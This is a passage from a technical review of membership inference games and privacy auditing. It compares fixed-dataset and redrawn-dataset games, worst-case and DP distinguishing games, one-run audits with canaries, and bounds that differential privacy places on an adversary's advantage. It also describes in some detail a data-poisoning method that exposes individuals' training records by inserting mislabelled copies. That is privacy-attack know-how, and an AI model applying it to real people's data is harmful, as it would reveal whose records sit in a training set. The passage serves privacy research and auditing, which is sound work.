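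All of this assumes that the adversary has the right values for the patient. Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge (2026), in *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, question the assumption behind existing attacks on published statistics that the adversary holds the exact data used in the study. Azize and Basu's analysis partly covers this case. If the adversary tests for a record z′ when the patient's true record is z, the leakage score becomes

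(1/n) · Σ (z′_j − μ_j)(z_j − μ_j)/σ_j².

The score stays high if the two records differ from the population mean in the same directions, and is near zero if their deviations are unrelated. Last year's blood test is therefore more useful to the adversary the more the patient's unusual values persist.

The published average also shows how strongly the adversary's advantage depends on redrawing S. Computing a mean involves no randomness, so the adversary is uncertain only about the other patients. If S is fixed, only two averages are possible. An adversary who knows S can compute both and win every round, unless the record leaves the average unchanged. For the same typical patient, the adversary's advantage is therefore 0.08 in the fixed-record game and 1 in the fixed-record-and-dataset game.

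### Redrawn datasets and the actual one

*Lost in the Averages*, a study from Imperial College London in the pre-proceedings of the data privacy workshop DPM (2025), tests how much this choice matters for real systems. In its "traditional" game, which is a fixed-record game, the researcher samples a new dataset from a large pool for every model, and half of these datasets include the target. Its "model-seeded" game keeps the dataset behind the actual release. Half the models train on that dataset unchanged, and the other half train on a copy in which another record replaces the target. Every model has its own random seed.

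The model-seeded game is nearly the same as the game of Ye and colleagues that fixes both the record and the dataset. The replacement record varies from model to model, but the study's results suggest that this has only a minor effect. Researchers had previously used the leave-one-out design only to audit differential privacy guarantees.

The researchers tested two synthetic data generators, Synthpop and Baynet, which learn from real records and produce artificial ones to publish in their place. They trained the generators on 1,000 records from Adult, a US census dataset, and on 1,000 records from the UK census. They also trained two classifiers, a small neural network on 2,000 Adult records and a larger image network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The adversary had data from the same population but none of the records in the target dataset. It attacked the classifiers with LiRA and the generators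 with a method based on queries to the synthetic data.

The study mainly measures the risk to a record by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random model trained with the record than to a random model trained without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The researchers used 1,000 models for each record and generator because, with that many, repeated estimates of the AUC varied by only about 0.01.

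The traditional game missed up to 94% of the records that were at high risk in their actual dataset, with the highest share for Synthpop on Adult. The gap between the two games tended to be larger for smaller datasets and for models without strong differential privacy.

The traditional game understates risk for some records, but not on average. Over 500 target records from Adult, the mean AUC against Synthpop was 0.600 in the traditional game and 0.601 in the model-seeded game, but the scores varied less in the traditional game, with a standard deviation of 0.060 compared with 0.092. A record that is badly exposed in the actual dataset may be fairly safe in most others, so averaging over datasets pulls its score towards the middle.

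A rough calculation shows how this can hide nearly all the high-risk records. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and "high risk" means an AUC above 0.8, about 1.5% of records qualify in the model-seeded game, but only about 0.04% in the traditional game. Even if every record flagged by the traditional game were also high-risk in the model-seeded game, the traditional game would miss 97% of the high-risk records. The share missed depends on the AUC threshold the auditor chooses, so the 94% is not a general error rate for the traditional game.

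The study also tests the averaging explanation directly. If a record's traditional score really is the mean of its model-seeded scores over many datasets, the correlation between the two scores across records should be about

(standard deviation of traditional scores) / (standard deviation of model-seeded scores).

The measured AUCs fit this fairly well:

| System and data | Correlation between the games | Ratio of standard deviations |
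|---|---|---|
| Synthpop, Adult | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Baynet, Adult | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Synthpop, UK census | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Baynet, UK census | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in model-seeded risk that the traditional score accounts for. This is only about 42% for Synthpop on Adult, so apart from some measurement error, most of the difference in risk between people depends on who else is in the dataset. The share is about 77% on CIFAR-10, so the traditional game is a much better guide there. The evidence is strong for small tables of personal records and weaker for large models, where the researchers tested one architecture. They also note that other attacks might be less sensitive to the choice of game.

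### What the adversary knows about the other records

In a further experiment with Synthpop and Adult, the researchers gave the adversary far more information. In the model-seeded game, this stronger adversary knew the entire target dataset. In the traditional game, it knew the datasets that the researchers had sampled for the evaluation. The mean AUCs over 500 target records were:

| Adversary | Traditional game | Model-seeded game |
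|---|---|---|
| Has only similar data | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| Knows the evaluation datasets | 0.636 | 0.792 |

In the traditional game, the extra knowledge barely helped, because the adversary had to find one rule that worked for models trained on many different datasets. In the model-seeded game, the adversary could tailor its attack to the dataset used to train the target model. A researcher who ran only the traditional game might wrongly conclude that an organisation needn't worry about outsiders who know some of its records.

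Humphries and colleagues object that such an adversary knows far too much, and their objection applies to this experiment. The Imperial College researchers acknowledge that their stronger adversary may be unrealistic. They suggest that a real one might have partial knowledge, such as information leaked by the synthetic data itself or the records most similar to the target's. The AUC of 0.792 best describes what an unusually well-informed insider could achieve. Quoting it as the risk from an ordinary outsider would be open to Jebreel and colleagues' complaint that membership attacks make models look more dangerous than they are.

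The objection doesn't apply to the main result, though, because the adversary in the comparison that produced the 94% had no records from the target dataset, even though the dataset stayed fixed from round to round. What a game holds fixed and what its adversary knows are separate choices. They are easy to confuse because the best possible adversary in a fixed-dataset game does know the data.

A better argument for redrawing the data is that the average over datasets reflects how much confidence the adversary can justify. An adversary who doesn't know S also doesn't know whether the target is unusually exposed in it. Suppose an attack on one person's record has an AUC of 0.9 in the actual dataset and 0.6 on average over other datasets. Unless the release reveals that the target is unusually exposed in the actual dataset, the adversary can justify only the confidence that goes with 0.6.

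The average also suits decisions made before the data exist. A statistics office choosing a generator for many future releases wants one that works well across datasets. A patient deciding whether to join a study doesn't yet know who else will join.

An owner about to publish a model, by contrast, knows the other records, and the people at risk are the ones in the dataset. If the attack usually gives the right answer about one of them, that person is exposed, even if the adversary can't tell how reliable the attack is in this case. Ye and colleagues likewise define a model's leakage about a record by comparing the model with one trained on the same dataset without that record. A fixed dataset is therefore the better choice for a release decision, with an adversary who knows only as much about the dataset as a real attacker plausibly would.

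Even in this game, the challenger trains new models with new seeds and averages over them, so the result doesn't measure the leakage from the exact model that the owner publishes. Some averaging is unavoidable, because once the record, the dataset and the model are all fixed, an adversary with a deterministic rule is either right or wrong, and there is no rate to measure. Other studies have found unstable lists of vulnerable records, which suggests that the variation between seeds can be considerable.

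### The cost of retraining

An audit takes more computation when the dataset is fixed. Researchers who redraw the data can use one batch of models to test many targets, as with LiRA's reference models. With a fixed dataset, they can still reuse the models trained on all of it for every target, but the models trained without a particular record are useful only for that record. If an audit uses 1,000 models per record, half of them trained without it, each additional target requires 500 new training runs.

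For the Imperial College study's generators, training the attack and running both games took between 1.2 and 4.2 hours of processor time per record. At the lower figure, auditing all 1,000 records in a dataset would take 1,200 hours of processor time, or about half a day on a machine with 96 processors. That is practical for a hospital releasing a small table, but not for a developer whose model takes days to train once.

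Even methods that share models between targets can require too much computation. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues say that the leading methods need hundreds of shadow models with the same architecture as the target model. They consider this impractical for many uses, especially for large models and for developers who want to repeat the audit as they work. They instead propose using the by-products of training to identify the most vulnerable training records.

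Ted, whose blog covers synthetic data, similarly complains that audits comparing two datasets that differ in one record require a complete run of the generator for every trial. But the auditor can choose whose risk to measure by choosing the record, and can narrow the margin of error by running more trials.

An auditor who lacks the resources to run the model-seeded game on every record in the fixed dataset could use the traditional game to choose which records to test. Ranking records by their traditional scores works better for this than applying the same threshold to both sets of scores, which produced the 94% miss rate. If the two games' scores for Synthpop and Adult followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, the top fifth of records in the traditional game would include more than 80% of those with a model-seeded AUC above 0.8. The auditor could then run the model-seeded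 game on that fifth alone, but would miss some of the people whose risk comes mainly from the other records in the dataset.

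## Worst-case games, in which the adversary chooses the target or the data

A game with a fixed record measures the risk to the person the auditor picked, so it may miss the person most at risk. In a worst-case game, the adversary picks the target, and in the strongest version it also picks the rest of the training set. If the adversary gains little even from its best choice, nobody in the training set is at much risk, and the auditor doesn't need to work out beforehand who is most exposed.

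A change that lowers the average privacy risk can raise it for a few people. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found this effect in classifiers trained under a fairness constraint, which forces the error rates of different demographic groups to be nearly equal. They define a record's privacy risk as the best adversary's probability of guessing its membership correctly. In simulated data with four subgroups, the constraint lowered the average risk by 0.015 to 0.02 in three of them but raised it by 0.069 in the smallest, where the unconstrained model had been least accurate. The overall average still fell because that subgroup made up only about 2% of the population.

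For one record, the risk rose from 0.63 to 0.93, so the advantage rose from 0.26 to 0.86. The record was among the twenty with the highest risk under the constraint, and the estimates came from 30 random splits of the data, so chance may explain part of the jump. Chang and Shokri argue that the general pattern arises because a model has trouble learning a small, varied group and meets the constraint by memorising the group's training records.

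### Targets drawn by a stated rule

An auditor can go part of the way towards the worst case by stating a rule for picking targets. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, build such a rule into a game about synthetic text, which a data holder generates from private records and publishes in their place. A round runs as follows:

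1. A rule selects a pool of records from a large corpus, such as those least like the rest or those with a rare label.
2. The challenger draws the target z at random from the pool and flips a fair coin to get b.
3. If b = 1, the private dataset consists of z and N − 1 records from outside the pool. If b = 0, it consists of N records from outside the pool.
4. The challenger generates synthetic text from the private dataset. The adversary receives the text and z, and guesses b.

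If the rule picks the pool at random, this is the average-case game. With any other rule, the adversary's extra success over the random pool measures how much it gains by targeting a particular kind of record.

Sun and colleagues ran the game on four datasets with three text generators. Without differential privacy, the best attacks reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on the high-risk pools, which was little or no better than on the random pools. With differential privacy, the AUC on the high-risk pools fell to between 0.55 and 0.65. It stayed above the AUC on the random pools at every privacy level they tested, so the noise protected ordinary records more than unusual ones.

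The remaining risk was also uneven within each pool, where a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of it. The records in that tenth changed between releases, and no attribute of a record predicted its risk. An auditor who tests only obvious outliers can therefore miss the most exposed records.

The design may exaggerate the risk to unusual records because the target is the only record from its pool in the private dataset. The adversary can therefore succeed by detecting that the dataset contained any record of that kind. In a real dataset, other unusual records would make the target somewhat harder to detect. Sun and colleagues confirmed the gap between unusual and random targets in a second design, which compares both with the same non-members, but there too the target is the only record from its pool in the dataset.

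### From choosing the target to choosing both datasets

Chang and Shokri's game leaves the choice of target entirely to the adversary:

1. The adversary chooses a record z and sends it to the challenger.
2. The challenger draws a training set S of n records from D and flips a fair coin to get b. If b = 1, the challenger overwrites a random record in S with z.
3. The challenger trains a model on S and gives the adversary its outputs.
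4. The adversary guesses b.

For any given z, this is a fixed-record game. The best adversary picks the z with the highest advantage, so the result is the worst case over targets but still an average over training sets.

The adversary can invent the target record instead of choosing a real person's. When the hospital published 400 averages over 10,000 patients, the best adversary's advantage was about 0.68 for a patient ten times as far from the mean as a typical one. For an invented patient thirty times as far from the mean as a typical one, it would be 0.997. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the averages doesn't solve this, because the adversary can always invent a more extreme patient. The hospital also has to cap the values any one record can contribute.

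The strong membership inference game is the "strong-adversary" game that Humphries and colleagues criticise. The adversary knows the other n − 1 training records and both candidates for the last one, so it can train any number of models with each candidate and compare them with the model it receives. But it doesn't choose any of the records, so the result applies to only one pair of training sets.

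In the DP distinguishing game, the adversary chooses n − 1 training records and two candidates for the remaining one. The challenger flips a coin to select a candidate and trains the model on all n records, and the adversary guesses which candidate was included. This game matches the definition of differential privacy, which requires an inequality to hold for every two training sets that differ in one record. If the inequality fails badly for even one pair, however unusual, the adversary can choose that pair.

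### Adversaries with the answer built in

The released-model game can't support a claim about every possible adversary, because one possible adversary has the list of members built in. Games in which someone fixes or chooses the target can have the same flaw. Salem and colleagues compare it to a known difficulty with hash functions, which turn inputs of any length into short strings. There are more inputs than strings, so at least two inputs must share a string. A program that prints two such inputs therefore exists, even if nobody knows how to write it, so no fixed hash function is secure against every possible program.

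Suppose an auditor names a patient and an existing training set and asks whether the patient is in it. If one program always answers "member" and another always answers "non-member", one of them is right in every round, although neither looks at the model.

The chosen-target, strong membership inference and DP distinguishing games avoid this as the fixed-record game does, by using the coin flip to determine what goes into the training set. Even an adversary who chose every record can't know b without the model, and the two constant programs are each right only half the time.

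When training involves no randomness, an adversary who knows both possible training sets can win every round without cheating, as with the published averages. These wins count as leakage because the adversary has to look at the model. For the same reason, a deterministic training algorithm can't satisfy differential privacy in any useful sense unless it ignores its data.

### Poisoning part of the training set

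Few outsiders can choose a whole training set, but many can contribute a little to one. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, study an adversary who adds a few records in order to expose someone else's. Their general game covers several kinds of attack. For membership inference, it works like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set S from D and flips a coin to decide whether to add the target z.
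2. The adversary, who knows z and D but not S, sends the challenger a limited number of poisoned records.
3. The challenger trains on S, the poisoned records and, if b = 1, the target.
4. The adversary queries the finished model and guesses b.

The adversary needs the original record to affect the model as much as possible. Adding many correct copies of the target reduces that effect, because the model then becomes confident about the target whether or not the original was in the training set. This makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

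For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the k closest training records. Suppose k = 3 and the target is an image of a ship. The adversary adds to the training set one copy labelled "ship", one copy labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "truck". If the original is in the training set, the three closest records are the original and the two exact copies, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered copy is the third closest record and "truck" wins. The adversary is right every time, provided that no other training record is as close to the target as the altered copy.

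No method this clean works on neural networks, so Tramèr and colleagues add copies of the target with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with a large influence. For one image of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was between 99.98% and 100% whether or not the image was in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the image was in the training set and between 0% and 2.4% when it was not, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the image was a member.

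They tested the method on 250 randomly chosen images at a time, using LiRA with 128 models, each trained on about 25,000 images. With eight mislabelled copies per target, the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 7% to 59%. The table gives this and other results:

| Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |
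| FPR when TPR is 50%, CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.05% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, safest 5% of CIFAR-10 images | 0.1% | 43% |

The result for the safest images took only four copies per target. For the 5% of images easiest to attack, the TPR was already 73% without poisoning, and poisoning added little. Poisoning brings ordinary records closer to the risk that outliers already face. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that worst-case guarantees matter to everyone, since a person protected today by their similarity to many others can lose that protection when a stranger adds a few records.

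Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies per target, a single confidence threshold for all images worked nearly as well as LiRA, so the adversary hardly needed reference models. The adversary did not need the exact target either. When it had only a similar-looking image, the TPR fell by a factor of less than 1.6. However, the copies of a target had to share the same wrong label, because giving each copy a different one made the attack worse than no poisoning at low false positive rates.

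In another experiment, the adversary supplied half the training data, as one of two hospitals might when they train a model together. It gave all its images the same label and targeted the other party's records in general. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 9% to 16%. Cryptographic protocols that let the hospitals train together without sharing their data don't prevent this attack, because the adversary follows the protocol and only has to supply poisoned data. Differential privacy limits the attack because it bounds the influence of each record in every dataset, including a poisoned one.

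### Replacing a record or removing it

In some of these games the coin decides between the target and another record, and in others between the target and nothing. These are the two kinds of adjacency in differential privacy, substitution and add-or-remove:

| Game | Who sets the target | Adversary's hold on the other records | Alternative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | A rule and a random draw | None | Another record |
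| Chosen target | The adversary | None | Another record |
| Poisoning | The challenger | Adds some of them | Nothing |
| Strong membership inference | Someone outside the game | Knows all of them | Another record |
| DP distinguishing | The adversary | Chooses all of them | Another record or nothing |

The difference can greatly affect the measured risk. An example is one step of DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training neural networks with differential privacy. For each record in a batch, the algorithm computes a gradient, a vector that describes how the record would change the model's weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit c, called the clipping norm, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

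Suppose the batch contains every record, the noise has standard deviation c in each direction, and the adversary knows all the other records. Let Δ be the distance between the two possible sums before the noise. Only the noise along the line between them matters, so the adversary faces the same problem as with the published averages, now with centres Δ/c standard deviations apart:

Advantage = 2Φ(Δ/(2c)) − 1.

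Setting ε to 0 in the exact formula for Gaussian noise from *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives the same result.

If the challenger removes the target, the sum moves by at most c, and the largest advantage is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.38. If the challenger replaces the target with a record whose gradient has length c and points the opposite way, the sum moves by 2c, and the advantage is 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 0.68. A replacement whose gradient is at right angles to the target's gives an advantage of about 0.52. The developer would have to double the noise to bring the worst-case advantage under replacement down to 0.38.

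Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record therefore implies only 2ε for replacing one. An auditor who ignores this can raise a false alarm. For example, if a developer correctly promises a maximum advantage of 0.38 under removal and the auditor measures 0.6 under replacement, the code may still be working as intended.

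Papers use different conventions for how neighboring datasets differ. Humphries and colleagues substitute one record for another and say that DP-SGD guarantees differential privacy in this sense, whereas Steinke and colleagues audit DP-SGD mainly for adding and removing records. Sun and colleagues relate their game to differential privacy through the addition of a record, although both datasets in the game have N records.

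In games that either add the target to the training set or leave it out, the size of the set also depends on the coin, so an adversary who learned the exact size would know whether the target was included. Salem and colleagues point out that models don't reveal this size.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

The value of ε that a developer publishes for DP-SGD comes from a mathematical proof. The proof may be too pessimistic, and the developer's code may not do what the proof assumes. An auditor can check by playing the DP distinguishing game many times. If the guarantee holds, the definition of differential privacy gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

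ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Applying the same reasoning to "non-member" answers gives a second lower limit, and the auditor takes the larger of the two. A lower limit above the published ε means the proof or the code contains an error. A limit far below ε is harder to interpret, because either the proof overestimates the privacy loss or the attack is too weak to reveal it.

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, investigated which of these explanations was right for DP-SGD. They split the adversary into a Crafter, which builds two datasets differing in one record, and a Distinguisher, which guesses which of them the challenger used. They then gave the adversary six increasingly powerful sets of abilities and typically ran 1,000 trials for each. Four of their results show the range:

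| Adversary's abilities | Data | ε from the proof | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target, outputs of the final model | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Crafted target, all intermediate models | Shopping records | 2 | 0.25 |
| The same, with a new crafted record at each step | Shopping records | 2 | 0.37 |
| Crafted gradients and a crafted dataset | Crafted | 4 | 3.6 |

The strongest adversary came close to the theoretical limit by nearly eliminating the other records' influence. It gave them the labels that the untrained model already predicted, so that they would barely change the weights, and set the learning rate to zero to keep the model fixed. Only the noise could then hide the inserted gradient. Nasr and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a much better guarantee for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker adversary.

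The 0.31 for the weakest adversary partly reflects the small number of trials. Its TPR was 0.017 and its FPR 0.002, which would give a lower limit of about 2.1 if chance were ignored. But an FPR that low is based on very few false positives, and the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.01. Even an adversary that won all 1,000 trials could establish a lower limit of only 5.6. The experiments with the weakest adversary alone took 3,000 GPU-hours, so running many more trials would have required a lot more computation.

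### Many coin flips in one training run

Steinke and colleagues replace the many training runs with one. Their auditor takes m records, often called canaries, and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor scores every canary, answers "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

The difficulty is that all the guesses concern the same model, so they aren't independent. Earlier auditors who used this shortcut had to assume that they were. Steinke and colleagues prove that the assumption is unnecessary. Take one canary and suppose, for the sake of the proof, that the results of the previous coins are known. Before training, the odds that this canary is a member are even. If δ = 0, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with a probability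 of at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

This holds for each guess in turn, whatever the earlier coins showed. Getting at least a given number of the r guesses right is therefore no more likely than getting at least that many heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with this probability. A positive δ adds a small correction.

Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. A success rate of 80% corresponds to an ε of ln 4, or about 1.39. The simplest of the paper's formulas allows for chance and, if we ignore δ, gives a lower bound on ε of 1.16 at 95% confidence.

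Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an adversary that could insert gradients and see every intermediate model. For theoretical values of ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the measured lower limits were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. They acknowledge that their stated confidence of 95% is somewhat too high, because they tried several numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result.

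The limits are well below the theoretical values, and better attacks wouldn't always close the gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show this with three algorithms that offer no differential privacy with δ = 0 at any finite ε, but that an auditor with one run can barely distinguish from safe ones:

- The first publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns one coin for certain and nothing about the others, and a single correct guess isn't statistical evidence.
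- The second publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The expected share of correct guesses is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%, because the single run will probably be one in which nothing leaks.
- The third takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them can only guess.

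The third algorithm shows what Keinan and colleagues call interference, a term they adapted from *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), which treats each coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel. The adversary in the DP distinguishing game knows all the other records, but in a one-run audit the other coins are also secret, which makes each canary harder to detect. The audit can still prove that a guarantee is false, but its adversary is weaker than the guarantee allows for. Audits with many runs don't have this limitation, and with the right pair of datasets they approach the true ε of any algorithm.

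Steinke and colleagues avoided interference between canaries by having each one alter a different weight of the model. Keinan and colleagues found that some overlap can be worthwhile because it allows more canaries. In a simulation of DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and ε = 2, the average lower limit on ε was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. They also propose telling the auditor the true answer after each guess, so that it can subtract the effect of the canaries it already knows about. In a simplified one-step test, results kept improving with this feedback but got worse beyond five canaries per weight without it.

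Interference is harder to avoid when the auditor sees only the final model. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits of this kind are much looser than those with access to the training process, and that one-run methods lose power as the number of audit records grows. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that LiRA can't easily help, because training its reference models would defeat the purpose of training only once. It instead designs canaries that are easy to detect but interfere less with one another. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor groups the canaries, trains on one from each group, and guesses which one was used.

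### Are these adversaries realistic?

Critics of worst-case games usually object that nobody will ever face such an adversary. Humphries and colleagues make this objection to the strong adversary, and Nasr and colleagues say that their own crafted dataset is unlikely to occur in practice. If a hospital lets outsiders only query a finished model, quoting the theoretical ε as their likely success would probably overstate the danger.

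An auditor uses the worst-case adversary as a test instrument. To check whether DP-SGD code adds enough noise, the auditor needs the most sensitive test available, whether or not a real attacker could carry it out. A published guarantee also has to hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The weak attack's lower limit of 0.31 doesn't show that a better attack on the same model would fail.

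Some of the abilities are also realistic. In federated learning, many participants train a model together by sending in gradients computed on their own devices. A malicious participant can see the intermediate models and send any gradient it likes. Nasr and colleagues therefore reject the common hope that a very large ε is harmless because practical attacks will be weaker. The poisoning attack doesn't need gradients or knowledge of other people's records, only the target record and a way to add a few mislabelled copies of it to the training data.

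The objection is strongest for a developer who trains centrally on data from trusted sources and releases only the final model. Even there, keeping the intermediate models secret may help less than expected, since Nasr and colleagues found that an adversary learned little more from them than from the final model. Preventing outsiders from inserting gradients made more difference than this secrecy. They think the most promising way to prove a smaller ε is to assume that the adversary can alter only training records, not gradients.

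## What a guarantee in one game implies in another

Developers often have a guarantee for one game but face an attack modeled by another. The proof for DP-SGD concerns an adversary who chooses the whole training set, but an outsider who queries the finished model is closer to the adversary in the average-case game. Salem and colleagues relate such games through reductions, which cryptographers use to extend a security proof from one problem to another.

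A game G₁ reduces to a game G₂ if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every adversary A against G₂, some adversary B against G₁ achieves

Adv(B in G₁) ≥ c · Adv(A in G₂).

In practice, B is usually a program that runs A and uses its answers. Salem and colleagues call a game p-resilient if no adversary's advantage in it exceeds p. If G₁ is p-resilient, then G₂ is (p/c)-resilient, because an attack on G₂ with an advantage above p/c would yield an attack on G₁ with an advantage above p.

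How useful this is depends on c. If c = 1, the guarantee carries over in full. If c = 1/1000, a limit of 0.01 on the advantage in G₁ becomes a limit of 10 in G₂, which rules out nothing because the advantage cannot exceed 1. A proof that one game reduces to another can therefore have no practical value.

### From the DP distinguishing game to the average-case game

Any attack that works in the average-case game works equally well in the DP distinguishing game. Given such an attack A, the DP adversary proceeds as follows:

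1. It draws n − 1 records and two candidates, z and z′, from D, and sends them all to the challenger.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin, trains on the n − 1 records plus z if b = 1 or z′ if b = 0, and returns the model.
3. The adversary gives A the model and z, and repeats A's answer.

A receives exactly what it would receive in the average-case game, so it wins just as often, and c = 1. The DP adversary could have chosen far more revealing records, and it never uses its knowledge of the other n − 1 records.

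A limit on the advantage in the DP distinguishing game therefore also limits the advantage in the average-case game. The same reasoning applies to the fixed-record, chosen-target and strong membership inference games, provided the guarantee covers the type of change the game makes, whether substitution or add-or-remove. The reasoning requires independent draws from a single distribution, so it fails for dependent data.

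### Why the converse fails

Suppose a training algorithm publishes only whether a particular record r is in its training set. Each draw from D produces r with probability p. In the average-case game, the coin decides between z and z′, so it can affect the output only if one of them is r. This happens with probability at most 2p, and otherwise the adversary can only guess, so its advantage is at most 2p. (The exact maximum is 2p(1 − p)^n.) If p is one in a million, the advantage is at most 0.000002.

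In the DP distinguishing game, the adversary picks r as one candidate, any other record as the second, and n − 1 further records, none of which is r. The output then always reveals the coin, so the advantage is 1.

Salem and colleagues prove the same point with a different algorithm. Each of n records is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the algorithm publishes their sum. In the average-case game, variation in the other n − 1 records hides the target's contribution, so the adversary's advantage is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records. A DP adversary knows the other records, so it can subtract them from the sum and obtain the target's record exactly.

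The two algorithms fail for different reasons. The first exposes a single record, and a fixed-record game for r would detect this even if the adversary knew nothing about the other records. The sum exposes no particular record, and only an adversary who knows a great deal about the other records can exploit it. An auditor who relies on a low average-case advantage therefore assumes that no record is much more exposed than the average and that no attacker knows most of the data.

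The average limits how many records can violate the first assumption. The best adversary's average-case advantage is the mean of its advantages on individual targets, none of which is negative. If the mean is at most 0.01, the advantage can exceed 0.5 for at most 2% of the population. In a training set of 10,000 people, that could still be about 200 people.

### Three bounds from differential privacy

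Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage against an ε-differentially private algorithm is at most e^ε − 1. Humphries and colleagues credit a tighter bound, 1 − e^−ε, to Erlingsson and colleagues, and prove a still tighter one, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The third bound combines the inequality that auditors use to estimate ε with its counterpart for "non-member" answers:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

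The left-hand sides add up to 1 + Advantage, and the right-hand sides to e^ε · (1 − Advantage) + 2δ. Rearranging gives

Advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The two older bounds follow from the first inequality alone. With δ = 0, it implies that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR and also at most (1 − e^−ε) · TPR. Setting the FPR to 1 in the first expression gives the bound of Yeom and colleagues, and setting the TPR to 1 in the second gives the other bound. But an adversary with either rate at 1 has no advantage. If the FPR is 1, the TPR can't be higher, and if the TPR is 1, the second inequality implies that the FPR is also 1.

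| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^−ε | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The first bound is vacuous at ε = 1, since no advantage can exceed 1. The third bound can't be improved for ε-DP algorithms in general. An algorithm that publishes whether r is in the training set, but gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), satisfies ε-DP and reaches the bound in the DP distinguishing game.

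An advantage of 0.46 corresponds to guessing correctly 73% of the time, which is the upper bound e^ε/(e^ε + 1) at ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues use this bound in one-run audits, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also derives it.

The average-case game replaces a record, so an ε of 1 for adding or removing a record becomes 2 in the formula, which raises the bound from 0.46 to 0.76.

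The formula can also greatly overstate the risk from a particular algorithm, because a single pair of ε and δ describes the algorithm incompletely. The single DP-SGD step from earlier had a largest possible advantage of 0.38 under removal. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.4 and δ = 0.00001, for which the formula gives 0.98. A developer can avoid this overstatement by setting ε to 0 and computing the smallest δ for which the algorithm satisfies differential privacy, because that δ is the largest possible advantage.

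### Attribute inference

In attribute inference, the adversary knows part of a record and tries to infer the rest, such as a diagnosis. In Yeom and colleagues' game, the target is drawn as in the average-case game, but the adversary does not see the sensitive attribute. The advantage is the adversary's success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members, so patterns that hold equally well for the whole population do not increase it.

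An attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack. The adversary hides the target's diagnosis, runs the attribute attack to guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. The membership attack's TPR and FPR are the attribute attack's success rates on members and non-members, so the two attacks have the same advantage. Any bound on membership advantage, including the DP bounds, therefore also applies to attribute advantage with c = 1.

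In the reverse direction, a limit on attribute inference implies a much weaker limit on membership inference. Suppose the attribute has m possible values and, together with what the adversary knows, determines the record. The adversary can fill in a random value and output it if a membership attack classifies the completed record as a member. The value is correct with probability 1/m, so the adversary's advantage is 1/m of the membership attack's. Age has 73 possible values in the Adult census data, so a limit of 0.01 on attribute inference advantage implies a limit of 0.73 on membership inference advantage.

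Yeom and colleagues also tried a better version, which tests every possible value of the attribute and outputs the most common of those the membership attack accepts. On heavily overfitted models, this version could beat an earlier attack designed for attribute inference by a wide margin. The factor of 1/m therefore applies to one simple attack and doesn't mean that attributes with many values are safe.

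### Data reconstruction

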